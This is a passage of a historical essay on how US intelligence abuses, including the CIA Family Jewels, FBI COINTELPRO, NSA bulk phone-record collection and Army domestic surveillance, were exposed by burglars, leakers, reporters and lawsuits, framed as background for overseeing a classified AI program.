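# How US intelligence abuses came to light, and what that implies for a classified AI effort

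## What it means for a secret abuse to come to light

In this history, an abuse is conduct by an intelligence program that a court, an official inquiry or the agency itself later judged illegal or improper. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, US intelligence agencies committed abuses in a number of secret programs. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Congress created in 1947 to gather intelligence abroad, opened private mail and gave drugs to people who did not know they were part of an experiment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, received copies of telegrams entering and leaving the country. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran COINTELPRO, a covert effort to disrupt and discredit domestic political groups.

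Formal oversight consists of the bodies with a legal duty to check the agencies: committees of Congress, inspectors general, a surveillance court and review boards. According to a familiar reading of the history, these bodies rarely found an abuse first, and the public learned most of what it knows from burglars, leakers, reporters and people who sued. Senator Frank Church, who led the best-known inquiry of the 1970s, complained that "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog" (Levin Center, *Frank Church and the Church Committee*).

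A classified AI effort is a program that the government runs or directs to build or use advanced AI, and whose work is secret by law. It would fall under the same secrecy rules as intelligence programs, and the public would depend on the same channels to learn of any wrongdoing.

### The stages of exposure

An abuse can pass through five stages on its way into the open:

1. **Known inside the program.** The people running it know what they are doing, though they may believe it lawful.
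2. **Known to an overseer.** A committee member, an inspector general or a judge learns of the conduct.
3. **Published.** The public can learn of it for the first time.
4. **Officially confirmed.** The government admits the conduct, or a public body documents it.
5. **Acted on.** Someone stops the conduct, punishes it or changes the rules that allowed it.

Real cases skip stages or take them out of order. A burglar or a reporter may learn of a program before any overseer does, so first detection means the first time anyone outside the program's chain of command learned of the conduct and recognised it as a possible wrong. The exposure lag is the number of years between a program's start and first publication, even if an overseer learned of it privately in between.

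The CIA file known as the "Family Jewels" shows how far apart the stages can be. Snider tells the story in *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008. In 1973 the agency's director, James Schlesinger, discovered that his staff had kept from him the CIA's part in a White House burglary scandal. He demanded to be told of anything else in the agency's past with "flap potential". The CIA's inspector general, then an internal officer, compiled 693 pages on mail opening, surveillance of Americans, break-ins, drug experiments and dealings with organised crime over plans to kill Fidel Castro.

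Schlesinger moved to another post before he could deal with the file. His successor, William Colby, privately told four of the agency's overseers in Congress about it shortly before his Senate confirmation hearing. Three accepted his assurance that the activities were over. The fourth, Representative Lucien Nedzi, asked for the file, read it, and took no further action. Nedzi said that year that the scope of real congressional oversight remained "unformed and uncertain". The public learned of the file and much of its contents from a newspaper story in December 1974. The next month, Colby answered the allegations before two Senate subcommittees, which released his testimony at once. Church's inquiry documented the abuses in 1976, and the main reforms followed between then and 1978.

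Four members of Congress were the first people outside the CIA to know of the Family Jewels file, and they knew only because Colby told them. The public learned of it from a newspaper. If Colby's assurance was true, the conduct had stopped before the four members or the newspaper became involved, but the laws changed only after publication. Snider describes Colby's briefings, then writes within a few pages that the oversight subcommittees "had known nothing of these activities". Both statements can be true if four men's private knowledge does not count as a committee's knowledge. It probably should count when judging oversight, because those four had the authority to start an inquiry and did not use it.

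### Three versions of the claim

The claim that formal oversight rarely found abuses first is really three claims, and a single case can support one while contradicting another.

- **Formal oversight was rarely first to know.** The test is who made the first detection.
- **Formal oversight was rarely first to tell the public.** The test is who was behind first publication.
- **Formal oversight was rarely first to force a change.** The test is whose action led to the end of the conduct or to new rules.

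The claim about telling the public is the easiest to establish and probably the least damaging, because overseers receive secrets on condition that they keep them. A committee that discovered an abuse and quietly ended it would have done much of its job without telling the public anything.

Whether overseers knew first matters more to anyone designing oversight, but it is harder to test. Historians can count only the abuses that became public. If an inspector general caught a program early and closed it down in secret, the case may still be secret, and its absence from the record makes formal oversight look less effective than it was. Abuses that nobody caught are also missing, so the record overstates how well every channel worked. The Family Jewels raise another problem, because overseers who know only what an agency volunteers depend on the agency to remain candid.

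Only Congress can pass a statute and only a judge can rule a program unlawful, so formal bodies nearly always take the last step in forcing a change. To explain the change, we have to trace who or what pushed them to take that step.

### How the secrecy works

Classification is the executive branch's system for marking information as secret. President Obama's 2009 executive order set three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to how much harm officials would expect from disclosure. To read a classified document, a person must have a security clearance and need to know the contents for their work. The order forbade officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, but the officials who apply the markings often work for the agency whose conduct is in question.

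Compartmentation further limits access to named people, so even a colleague with the highest clearance may not know that a program exists. It has applied to Congress from the beginning. In the late 1940s, as Snider recounts, the secretary of state agreed with a House committee chairman that only "a very few congressional leaders" should know about the secret intelligence budget. Since 1980, the law has allowed presidents to limit advance notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight leaders of Congress.

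The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. Agencies may withhold properly classified material, and a 1984 law exempted many of the CIA's operational files from requests. Requesters must also describe the records they want, which is difficult when the program's existence is secret.

Leaking and whistleblowing are often confused. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of secret information to the press or the public. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing, through official channels or outside them. An employee who complains to an inspector general, for example, is a whistleblower but has not leaked anything.

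### The formal overseers

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished in 1984 between two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. In police-patrol oversight, it inspects them routinely. In fire-alarm oversight, it waits for outsiders to complain and then responds. For most of government, the fire alarm takes Congress little effort and works tolerably well, because farmers, patients or taxpayers notice when an agency treats them badly. But people usually don't notice when an agency secretly opens their mail. Secret programs therefore need patrols more than ordinary ones, yet Congress hardly patrolled the CIA during the agency's first quarter-century.

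Before 1975, small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees in each chamber approved the CIA's budget and could question its director. They had one or two staff members at first and typically kept no transcripts. Members had nowhere to store secret papers, so they handed documents and even their own notes back to the CIA. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met once in 1951, by Snider's account, and the Senate Appropriations subcommittee met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. When Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a joint committee to oversee the CIA in 1956, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of the existing overseers, told him that there was information "which I personally would rather not have". The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal, 59 to 27.

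Walter Pforzheimer, the agency's lawyer for congressional matters in those years, denied hiding anything and said the difficulty was getting members to sit still and listen. Congress may have been less neglectful than this suggests. In *Intelligence in Recent Public Literature*, a review of the historian David Barrett's book on the period, Snider credits Barrett with showing that relations between Congress and the CIA were "considerably more complicated" from the start. Even so, attentive chairmen who relied on private talks with the director could not easily discover something he preferred not to mention.

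The December 1974 story led to three temporary investigations in 1975. President Gerald Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to examine CIA activities inside the United States. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a select committee under Church, which interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The House set up its own committee under Nedzi, but his colleagues turned against him when the *New York Times* reported that he had known about the Family Jewels. Representative Otis Pike replaced him in July, and the committee focused on what intelligence cost and how well it predicted events. The House voted to suppress the committee's report, but the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly, printed a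 leaked version in February 1976. In *Looking for a Rogue Elephant*, Haines describes these congressional investigations as the first in which CIA officials faced hostile committees intent on exposing abuses.

The Senate created its permanent Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 May 1976 by 72 votes to 22. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* stresses that the committee's powers were unusual because it could authorise budgets and approve legislation as well as investigate. The House created its own permanent committee on 14 July 1977. *H. Res. 658* (1977) charged it with making "continuing studies" of intelligence programs, which is the language of police-patrol oversight.

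The committees' main legal tool is the agencies' duty to inform them. A presidential order of 1978, and then a law for fiscal year 1981, required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* explains that the law also requires agencies to report their own illegal activities and significant failures. But an agency that breaks one law may also break the reporting law, and an agency that believes its program is lawful will see no illegality to report. The Senate claimed more power to inform the public than it has generally used. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says the Senate chose a resolution over a statute because of a dispute about declassification. A resolution let the committee assert a power to release secrets without an immediate constitutional fight with the president.

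The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a court that meets in secret and hears only the government's side. To approve an ordinary application, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, under which the court approved general procedures for up to a year at a time and the agencies chose foreign targets abroad without individual orders. The court can demand corrections or refuse approval. Its rulings are secret at first, and redacted versions often appear several months later, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing orders continue under the court's supervision until they expire.

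The officer who compiled the Family Jewels was part of the agency he was examining. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to rebels in Nicaragua. Afterwards, in 1989, Congress gave the CIA an inspector general whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The inspector general must tell the intelligence committees about serious problems and send them a report twice a year. In 2010 Congress added an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, who can look across agencies and receives complaints that employees want to bring to Congress. Inspectors general work inside the secrecy system and can read the files, but they can only recommend changes, and the agency's leadership decides whether to adopt them.

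**The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2004, independent since 2007).** This five-member board reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on civil liberties. It can read classified material and publish findings, but it cannot order an agency to stop. It needs a quorum of three to conduct oversight business and has lacked one since President Trump removed its Democratic members in 2025. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that the board had one member left in April 2026 and that staff were issuing reports under a special policy for operating without a quorum.

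Two of the former members sued. The case was still before an appeals court in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with them. Their case will be hard to win. According to the summary in Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, the Supreme Court ruled in June that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies.

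## Stolen and copied files: the 1971 FBI burglary and the 2013 NSA documents

In March 1971 eight anti-war activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took its files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, copied a far larger set of documents and gave them to journalists. Both acts were crimes, and new legal limits on surveillance followed both. The burglars exposed programs that most overseers had never heard of, whereas Snowden's best-known disclosure concerned a program that overseers had approved many times.

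### COINTELPRO before the break-in

The FBI opened its first COINTELPRO program in 1956, against the Communist Party. It added others against the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, black organisations in 1967, and the student and anti-war left in 1968. The name was short for "counterintelligence program", but the work went well beyond gathering intelligence. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study based on more than 20,000 pages of FBI records, describes how the FBI sent anonymous letters accusing people of adultery, contacted employers to get targets fired, and spread false rumours that group members were police informers. Some of the work was petty, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators.

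Nobody outside the Bureau was supposed to know that COINTELPRO existed, but some outsiders probably heard about parts of it. Between the late 1950s and the mid-1960s, FBI staff wrote briefing papers for Director J. Edgar Hoover to use in secret testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee. The FBI later gave these papers to the Church Committee. One openly described "disruptive techniques and psychological warfare" against the Communist Party. Hoover also had a briefing paper for a 1958 Cabinet meeting, and he sent letters to several attorneys general that hinted at the Klan program. No transcripts survive, so nobody can tell how much of the material in the briefing papers he presented.

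The FBI could not show that it had told anyone outside the Bureau about the other three programs, or about the techniques most likely to get people hurt. The committee also found no sign that the officials who received the hints had objected or asked for more. If the subcommittee did hear what was in those papers, it learned of the conduct but did not recognise it as a possible wrong, so this was not the first detection.

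### From the break-in to the newspaper

William Davidon, a physics professor at Haverford College, suspected that the government was planting informers in the anti-war movement but had no proof. Betty Medsger, who reported the story in 1971 and later wrote a book about the burglars, told PBS NewsHour that Davidon felt sure no official would find the evidence, because Hoover was immune to investigation. Davidon's recruits included John Raines, a religion professor; Raines's wife, Bonnie; and Keith Forsyth, a cab driver who took a correspondence course in picking locks.

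The burglars watched the office for months. It had no alarm and its filing cabinets were unlocked, according to the Press Herald, though a guard at the courthouse opposite had a clear view of the door. They broke in on 8 March, while much of the country was following a heavyweight title fight between Muhammad Ali and Joe Frazier. The FBI's investigation ran to 34,000 pages and never identified the burglars.

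The group sent copies to two members of Congress and three newspapers. Senator George McGovern and Representative Parren Mitchell handed theirs to the FBI. KQED reported that the journalists were Tom Wicker of the *New York Times*, Jack Nelson of the *Los Angeles Times* and Medsger, then a newcomer at the *Washington Post*. MuckRock's *Remembering the burglary that broke COINTELPRO* (2019), an interview with Medsger, recounts that the other two papers alerted the FBI and held off publishing. Medsger thinks it did not occur to the *New York Times* staff who saw the files to write about them, and that she might have reacted the same way had she been in Washington longer.

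The *Post*'s publisher, Katharine Graham, decided to print the story, according to WHYY's *After exposing FBI’s agenda against left in ’71, burglars leave the shadows*. On 24 March the paper described how the FBI had used local police, letter carriers and campus employees to watch black and student activists at one college. Saris's *Stolen Reports Reveal FBI Undercover Activities* reported that month that the FBI had confirmed the files were genuine. One file encouraged agents to "enhance the paranoia" among dissidents and make them imagine an agent behind every mailbox. Some members of Congress called for an investigation of the FBI, but by Medsger's account, Congress declined in April to conduct one.

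The FBI moved faster, and on 27 April, five weeks after the *Post*'s story, it ended all the COINTELPRO programs still running, citing "security reasons". The public still did not know that the programs existed. Medsger later worked out from the FBI's files that its leaders had been alarmed because she had quoted a document that came with a cover sheet bearing the word COINTELPRO. They realised that she must have the cover sheet too.

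The burglars and the *Post* therefore forced the programs to close before they knew what the programs were. The order closing them still let agents propose similar actions case by case. The Church Committee learned of three later operations and could not rule out more, since the FBI held over 500,000 case files and nobody had searched them all.

### The routing slip and the lawsuit

The cover sheet was a routing slip captioned "COINTELPRO—New Left", with instructions for agents on handling the attached article about student protest. Hoover wanted college administrators to read the article. Agents were to give it openly to friendly administrators and send it anonymously to unfriendly ones.

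Carl Stern, who covered the Justice Department for NBC News, noticed the slip a year after the burglary. Eddington's *Happy FBI Burglary Day*, which draws on Medsger's book, places the discovery in the office of the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 1972. The committee already had the document and the authority to demand an explanation from the FBI, but it was Stern, a visitor, who asked for one.

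Stern requested the documents that explained the word. The Justice Department refused him for nearly a year, and he and NBC sued under FOIA in early 1973. Judge Parker ruled for Stern on 25 September in *Stern v. Richardson* (1973). In early December, the government released four pages confirming that Hoover had ordered agents to disrupt the anti-war movement and the wider left. Columbia Journalism School's *1973* dates Stern's broadcast to 6 December, 17 years after the first program began.

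One day before the broadcast, Clarence Kelley, who had become FBI director that year, sent his field offices a memorandum forbidding any investigative activity that could abridge citizens' constitutional rights. The Justice Department later cited this memorandum as evidence that the FBI had corrected the problem. The timing suggests Kelley was responding at least partly to the release that Stern had forced.

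### The Justice Department's report

William Saxbe became attorney general in January 1974 and set up a committee under Henry Petersen, head of the department's Criminal Division, to review the programs. The Church Committee pointed out that the department had opened no inquiry of its own in the nearly three years since the burglary. Petersen's lawyers agreed to work from summaries the FBI prepared, and they checked only a sample against the originals.

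Some of the summaries were badly misleading. In one, the FBI described an anonymous letter that would "drive a wedge" between the Black Panthers and a Chicago gang, the Blackstone Rangers. In the original memorandum, agents planned to use the letter to tell the gang's leader that the Panthers had ordered his killing. They noted that the gang was prone to shooting and that the letter might lead to reprisals.

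Petersen's committee counted 3,208 proposed actions, of which FBI headquarters had approved 2,340. It found known results in 516 cases. The Church Committee later put the number of approved actions at 2,370, and a further search of field offices found five operations that Petersen's committee had missed. Petersen's committee advised against a criminal investigation, partly because it considered the interference with free speech "insubstantial". It reached that view by treating each kind of action as a small percentage of the total. Anonymous letters to spouses, for example, made up about one per cent.

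Saxbe released an edited version of the report on 18 November 1974. Four days earlier his deputy, Silberman, had sent the White House press secretary the answers Saxbe was to give reporters (*COINTELPRO*, 1974). If asked how the programs had come to light, Saxbe was to credit the burglary in Media. If asked whether a former attorney general had known that the programs had ended, he was to reply that all anyone had to do was read the papers. That reply was glib, because newspapers had printed the stolen files in 1971 without knowing what COINTELPRO was. The answers are good evidence that the burglary exposed the programs, since law enforcement officials had no wish to give burglars the credit.

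The same papers give a reason for the delay in publishing. Saxbe had described the findings to a Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FBI, and in June 1974 its members unanimously asked him to withhold the report for the time being. He later added that he did not know why. This explanation conveniently shifts the blame to Congress, but the hearing record in the House Judiciary Committee's *FBI Counterintelligence Programs* confirms one part of it, that Saxbe and Kelley had briefed the senators in closed session by 10 July.

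The House had been trying to get Petersen's report out. Representative Don Edwards, a former FBI agent who chaired the subcommittee on constitutional rights, said the Media files had first drawn his subcommittee's attention to the FBI's conduct. In June 1974 the full committee's chairman, Peter Rodino, asked for the report and also asked Congress's auditors to review the Bureau's operations. The auditors still had no access nearly six months later, and the Justice Department did not respond to two follow-up letters Rodino sent about the report in July and August. The department finally arranged to brief Edwards on a Saturday in November, but the *Washington Star-News* printed the whole story that morning. Four days later, Edwards and three colleagues kept a hearing open to the public by tying the vote on a motion to close it.

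### Which links were dispensable?

The files would probably have been published even without the *Post*. The burglars had sent them to three papers, and in March 1972 a small pacifist magazine, *WIN*, printed a large collection of them. But a story in *WIN* alone might not have frightened Hoover into closing the programs. The discovery did not depend on the Justice Department or the congressional committees, although their later inquiries established the scale of the programs.

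The same outcome is harder to imagine without the burglary. The most plausible other route to disclosure is a lawsuit that the Socialist Workers Party filed on 18 July 1973, several months before NBC's broadcast, alleging that government agencies had infiltrated and disrupted it. The court's opinion in *Socialist Workers Party v. Attorney General of US* (S.D.N.Y. 1986) describes a long fight over access to enormous government files. That suit might eventually have uncovered COINTELPRO, so Medsger goes too far in saying the public would never have found out without Stern's persistence. But the party sued more than two years after the Media files had shown Americans that the FBI spied on such groups, and it waited until 1986 for a judgment. Without the burglary, the programs might also have continued well past April 1971.

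The routing slip mattered because it gave Stern the word "COINTELPRO," without which he could not have described the files in a FOIA request. The burglars did not know the word either, and could not have known that a cover sheet would be one of the most valuable pages they took. No one else seems to have pursued it in the year before Stern saw it. A better-informed Congress could have used subpoenas in place of almost every later step, but it would first have needed a reason to investigate.

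### What overseers knew about the telephone records

The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in October 2001, on President George W. Bush's authority alone. The records listed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. In May 2006 the surveillance court began approving the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Government lawyers argued that nearly all call records were relevant, because analysts could trace a terrorist's contacts only by searching a complete collection.

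An analyst needed reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism before searching for it, but could then follow its contacts through three steps. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later gave an example in which each number has 75 new contacts, so the first step takes in 75 numbers, the second 5,625, and the third more than 420,000. A single search could therefore bring up calling records involving hundreds of thousands of numbers, nearly all belonging to people under no suspicion.

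The surveillance court knew all this, and by the summer of 2013, 14 of its judges had approved the program 34 times. They kept approving it after the court learned in 2009 that the NSA had been breaking the rules on searches. Members of the congressional intelligence and judiciary committees had received briefings. Before Congress voted to renew Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the administration prepared classified papers that other members could read in secure rooms. In 2011, however, the House Intelligence Committee did not send the rest of the House the letter offering that year's paper, so some newly elected members may have voted without knowing what they were renewing.

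A few overseers objected in public as far as secrecy allowed. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, both on the Intelligence Committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but they did not say what the interpretation was. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false but did not correct the public record.

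*USA Today* had already reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls with help from telephone companies. Two of the companies disputed the account, the government would not confirm it, and readers had no document to settle the matter. The exposure lag is under five years if measured to this story and almost twelve if measured to Snowden's disclosure.

### What Snowden published and what followed

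On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* printed a surveillance court order that Snowden had copied. It required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA its customers' call records every day, including records of purely local calls. Clapper acknowledged the program the next day, and later apologised for his answer to Wyden. COINTELPRO had taken more than two years to go from a first newspaper story to official confirmation. Confirmation came faster in 2013 mostly because Snowden had a signed order that set out what the company must hand over, while the burglars had a slip with an unexplained word on it.

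The public learned that the program existed and how officials had interpreted the statute. The court had approved the collection for seven years without issuing an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it. A judge wrote one in August 2013, two months after the *Guardian*'s story, and again found the program lawful.

In a January 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and that the government should end the program. The majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and valued the program for helping officials rule out domestic links to a plot.

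In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the program exceeded what Congress had authorised. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had brought the case. It was a Verizon customer, so it could use the published order to show that the NSA had collected its records. Months before Snowden's disclosure, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not prove that it affected them. The government argued that Congress had endorsed the surveillance court's interpretation of Section 215 by renewing the law. The appeals judges replied that Congress could not have endorsed a program that many of its members and all of the public did not know about.

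Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015. It ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records after a six-month transition. The telephone companies kept the records, and the government could request those connected to specific numbers. The act also allowed the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and required officials to review the court's significant opinions for release. As with COINTELPRO, formal bodies took the final steps. Official briefings and court approvals had gone on for several years, but the pressure on legislators, judges and board members to act came from the newspaper's reporting.

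The NSA program can fairly be called an abuse, as this history uses the word, because an official inquiry and a court judged it unlawful. The surveillance court's judges had examined the collection, but they did so in secret, heard only the government's lawyers, and reached a conclusion that other judges later rejected. More inspection would have done little to help, because the process lacked someone to argue against the government in court and readers who could see the judges' reasoning. The 2015 law partly supplied both. COINTELPRO was closer to a failure to look, at least for the three programs that the FBI apparently kept from everyone outside the bureau. Officials had enough hints about the other two to start asking questions.

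### The argument over legitimacy

Critics of unauthorised disclosure have several distinct objections, which apply unequally to the two cases.

The burglars broke the law without knowing what they would find. Davidon believed that the FBI was suppressing dissent, but if the files had not shown it, the group would have stolen them for nothing. By the burglars' own count, only about 40 per cent of the files, excluding manuals and routine forms, concerned political surveillance. Many of the rest dealt with ordinary crimes such as bank robbery. Eddington argues that citizens must sometimes break a law to expose a government's own crimes, and compares the burglars with people who helped slaves to escape. But those people disobeyed unjust laws, and laws against burglary are not unjust. The better defence is Davidon's own reasoning that no lawful route would have worked. The conduct of Congress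 in 1971 largely supports it.

This objection does not apply to Snowden, who had seen his evidence, but the objection about harm applies to him much more strongly. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy, and had done tremendous damage to national security. The stories drawn from his material covered spying on foreign governments, which is the NSA's lawful job. His defenders answer that he published nothing himself and relied on journalists to choose what the public needed to see, and that officials have never shown the public proof of most of the damage. Both sides rely partly on secret information. The committee's verdict deserves some caution because it had defended the telephone records program before the disclosure. The privacy board's finding that the program had made little difference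 concerns only that program, so it does not justify the disclosures about foreign targets.

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that people who disclose secrets often see only part of the picture and answer to nobody, and that the public cannot easily check their judgment because the surrounding facts remain secret. This objection seems stronger against Snowden than against the burglars. No overseer had reviewed the FBI's program against the New Left and allowed it, so the burglars overruled only Hoover, while Snowden overruled 14 judges and the committees that voters had indirectly entrusted with the decision.

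Eddington answers that the committees had forfeited this deference by becoming "willing partners in keeping the abuses secret". The charge is too broad, given Wyden's and Udall's efforts, but the objection does overlook that voters could not hold their representatives to account for approving an interpretation that voters were not allowed to read. Journalists provide a partial and not very consistent check on the person who discloses, since the three newspapers that received files from the Media burglary made different decisions about similar documents.

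Sagar would accept an unauthorised disclosure if it reveals an abuse of authority on clear evidence, does not harm public safety disproportionately, discloses no more than necessary, and comes from someone willing to be named. The Media burglars met some of these conditions, but most of them stayed anonymous until 2014, long after anyone could prosecute them. Snowden named himself within days, although he did so from Hong Kong and later settled in Russia, beyond the reach of an American court. The amount he took is the hardest thing to justify on Sagar's terms. If he had copied only the Verizon order and the papers explaining the telephone program, he would have met most of Sagar's conditions, and Congress would probably have passed much the same law.

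## Insiders who spoke and reporters who published

The Media burglars and Snowden gave journalists copies of official files. Reporters more often start with a person who has seen something troubling and can prove only part of it. The public then learns of the abuse only if the insider is willing to talk, a reporter finds a way to check the account, and an editor agrees to print it. Four disclosures between 1967 and 2005 happened this way. In two of them, a few members of Congress had already known about the conduct for more than a year.

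### The student association's secret income

The National Student Association was a federation of student governments that represented American students at international meetings. From the early 1950s the CIA secretly helped pay for its work abroad, to counter the Communist-led International Union of Students. The few association officers who knew had to take an oath of secrecy, according to a newspaper report of the time, *RAMPARTS CHARGES CIA INTIMIDATION*.

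Philip Sherburne, who became the association's president in 1965, wanted to end the arrangement quietly. The CIA wrote a secret history of what followed, which the National Archives has released with heavy redactions. Michael Wood, Sherburne's head of fundraising, threatened to resign unless he got more responsibility. In March 1966 Sherburne took him to lunch and explained that Wood could not have full control of fundraising because the CIA was a secret donor.

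Wood, who was 24, wanted Sherburne to renounce the CIA publicly. Time reported that Sherburne refused because the relationship was about to end and he saw nothing to gain from a scandal. Instead, he looked for other donors, asked contacts in Vice President Hubert Humphrey's office for help, and raised an extra $300,000.

Wood's superiors eventually fired him. According to *Spying on Students* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he left with a cache of financial papers, considered several publications, and chose *Ramparts*, a small radical magazine in San Francisco. Turner reported in *C.I.A. ROLE TRACED IN STUDENT GROUP* that Wood said he had first meant to make Sherburne and the other officers disclose the link themselves.

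Students for a Democratic Society, a rival group to the association's left, had already studied its annual reports and announced that it must be taking covert government money. In 1964 Representative Wright Patman, whose subcommittee was investigating tax-exempt foundations, had named several small funds that passed on CIA money, but he dropped the subject after talking to the agency. *Ramparts* still had to prove the association's connection to the CIA. Its reporters spent two months on the story and, according to the CIA's history in the National Archives, traced the association's grants to a handful of foundations with no visible income of their own. Time's *The Silent Service* criticized the article's clichés but called its facts "essentially accurate".

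The CIA had months of warning. It knew by the end of August 1966 that somebody in the association was talking, but a search for the source in September failed. According to another part of the history in the National Archives, a CIA officer was discussing the coming article with a White House aide by late January 1967. *Ramparts* later accused the CIA of trying to intimidate Sherburne into publicly denying the link, Harwood reported in the *Washington Post*.

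President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided to admit only a little. In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Katzenbach to President Johnson*, Katzenbach proposed a "bare bones admission" and warned that a fuller briefing would invite questions about related CIA programs. *Ramparts* announced its findings in full-page newspaper advertisements on 14 February 1967, and the State Department confirmed the subsidy the same day. *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* told embassies that Johnson had asked Katzenbach for an immediate review. Officials planned to deflect questions by saying they could not sensibly answer until the review was complete.

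On 29 March Johnson barred government agencies from secretly funding private groups. *LBJ Bars Secret CIA Funding of Private Groups*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, notes that agencies could still fund them openly.

The article made little difference to the student association's dealings with the CIA, because Sherburne's successor, Eugene Groves, had already decided to end them and was keeping two programs going while he found other money. But Johnson's order also covered every other private group the CIA was secretly paying. Wood's insistence on publicity therefore affected payments that Sherburne's quiet exit, though more considerate, would have left alone.

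### Captain Pyle and the Army's files

In 1968 Christopher Pyle, a captain who taught law at the Army Intelligence School in Baltimore, gave a class on the Army's role in riots. Afterwards an officer said that Pyle didn't know much about the subject and offered him a briefing, which Pyle described in *Christopher Pyle, Whistleblower Who Sparked Church Hearings of 1970s* (Democracy Now!, 2009). Across the base, thirteen teletype machines were printing reports from 1,500 plainclothes agents, who covered every demonstration of twenty people or more. His hosts also showed him a "mug book" of people the Army might round up in a disturbance. One of the first entries was Ralph Abernathy, a close associate of Martin Luther King.

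In 1965, the Army had created the command that ran this work. The command was supposed to gather intelligence on a city only when troops might have to go there, but its agents had gone on to monitor churches, politicians and peaceful opponents of the Vietnam War. The intelligence was often poor. The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* describes a commander who heard a recording of Coretta Scott King mentioning her husband's "I have a dream" speech and asked his staff to research the details of the dream.

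Pyle told a fellow instructor that he would write an article as soon as he left the Army, which he did that July. Common Dreams (2020) reported that the *New York Times* turned the article down. The *Washington Monthly*, a new magazine, printed it in January 1970, and 41 newspapers then carried it. Pyle was a whistleblower but not a leaker, because he took care not to release classified information.

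Some of the Army's civilian leaders had already been uneasy about the program. Undersecretary David McGiffert restricted covert operations in early 1969, just before leaving office, but his successors let the program resume within months. Robert Jordan, the Army's general counsel, mistakenly assured Congress that certain computers did not exist, then came across them on an inspection. Baskir (1974), who was chief counsel to the Senate subcommittee that took up Pyle's charges, tells this story from the investigators' side in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance*. Pyle, who worked on the same base as the program but had no part in it, was probably the first outsider to recognise it as wrong.

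### How Senator Ervin's inquiry survived

According to Democracy Now!, the article set off fifty congressional inquiries within a month. Jordan replied with a long, reassuring letter, and most of the members who had written to the Army lost interest, but Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, did not. His staff had come to the subject partly by luck, because one of them had an English neighbour who was taking citizenship classes and wanted to know how Pyle's article fitted with what the government was teaching prospective citizens.

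Pyle had also gone to Washington to look for an ally in Congress. He had explained the program to Senator Ervin's staff by the time Jordan's letter arrived, and they could see that it gave no details in response to any of Ervin's sixteen questions. The letter satisfied other members, probably because they had no such adviser.

The article helped Pyle mainly by bringing former agents to him, many of them his old students. He and another Army veteran, Ralph Stein, eventually interviewed 125. Most agreed to help on condition that he would go to jail before revealing their names. Reporters from the Newhouse news service, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *New York Times* did further interviews, and Baskir writes that the investigation could not have continued without their legwork. In a second article in July 1970, Pyle critiqued the Army's public statements, which were often accurate but incomplete.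 For example, the Army admitted that it kept a list of people active in past disturbances, but didn't mention that the list included people who had never been in one.

The inquiry nearly ended that autumn, when Ervin cancelled his hearings because he was too busy on the Senate floor. NBC revived it with a documentary on 1 December. John O'Brien, a former Army intelligence sergeant, saw the programme and wrote to the network and to the politicians who appeared in it. He said his unit in Illinois had watched elected officials as well as protesters.

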